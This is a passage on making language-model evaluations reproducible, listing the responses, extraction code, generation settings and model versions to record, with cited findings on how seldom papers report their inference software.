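To recalculate a score, another team needs only the saved responses with their question IDs, the answer key, the extraction and normalisation code, and the rules for missing answers and averaging. The averaging rule is easy to forget, but Biderman and colleagues note that averaging MMLU over its questions instead of its 57 subjects can change the result by several points. Babarytskyi and colleagues released the raw scores for every sentence pair and all 19 models, so anyone can recalculate their results on an ordinary computer.

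To run the evaluation again, the team needs much more. This list combines the main recommendations of Verma, Pape and colleagues, and Hochlehnert and colleagues:

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version of the model and tokenizer, numerical precision, any compression |
| Questions | Version of the dataset, question IDs and their order |
| Prompt | The complete text sent to the model, including the chat template and solved examples |
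| Generation | Temperature and other sampling settings, penalties, seeds, thinking mode, generation cap, stop conditions |
| Software and hardware | Engine and version, settings changed from their defaults, type and number of graphics cards |
| Extraction | Code and version, normalisation, treatment of several answers or none, any second model and its prompt |
| Results | Extracted answer and mark for each question, parse rate, share of responses that hit the cap, hand labels |

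A name such as "strict" or "flexible" can't replace the extraction code, because different evaluators use these words for different rules. The evaluator also needs to specify a fixed model version, because a label such as "latest" or "main" can point to different files a month later.

Many researchers don't report even basic details of their software. Pape and colleagues examined 9,018 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which researchers ran language models on their own systems. Researchers named the inference engine in only 36% of the 2,257 papers without released code. Nearly a third of the usable code repositories didn't list the software they depended on.

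Verma warns that even a complete list of settings doesn't guarantee the same text, because a response can also depend on which other requests the engine was processing at the time. For a closed service, Pape and colleagues recommend recording the provider, exact model name, date and all settings, and treating the result as true only for that date. If the provider later changes or withdraws the model, evaluators can check the score only from the saved responses.
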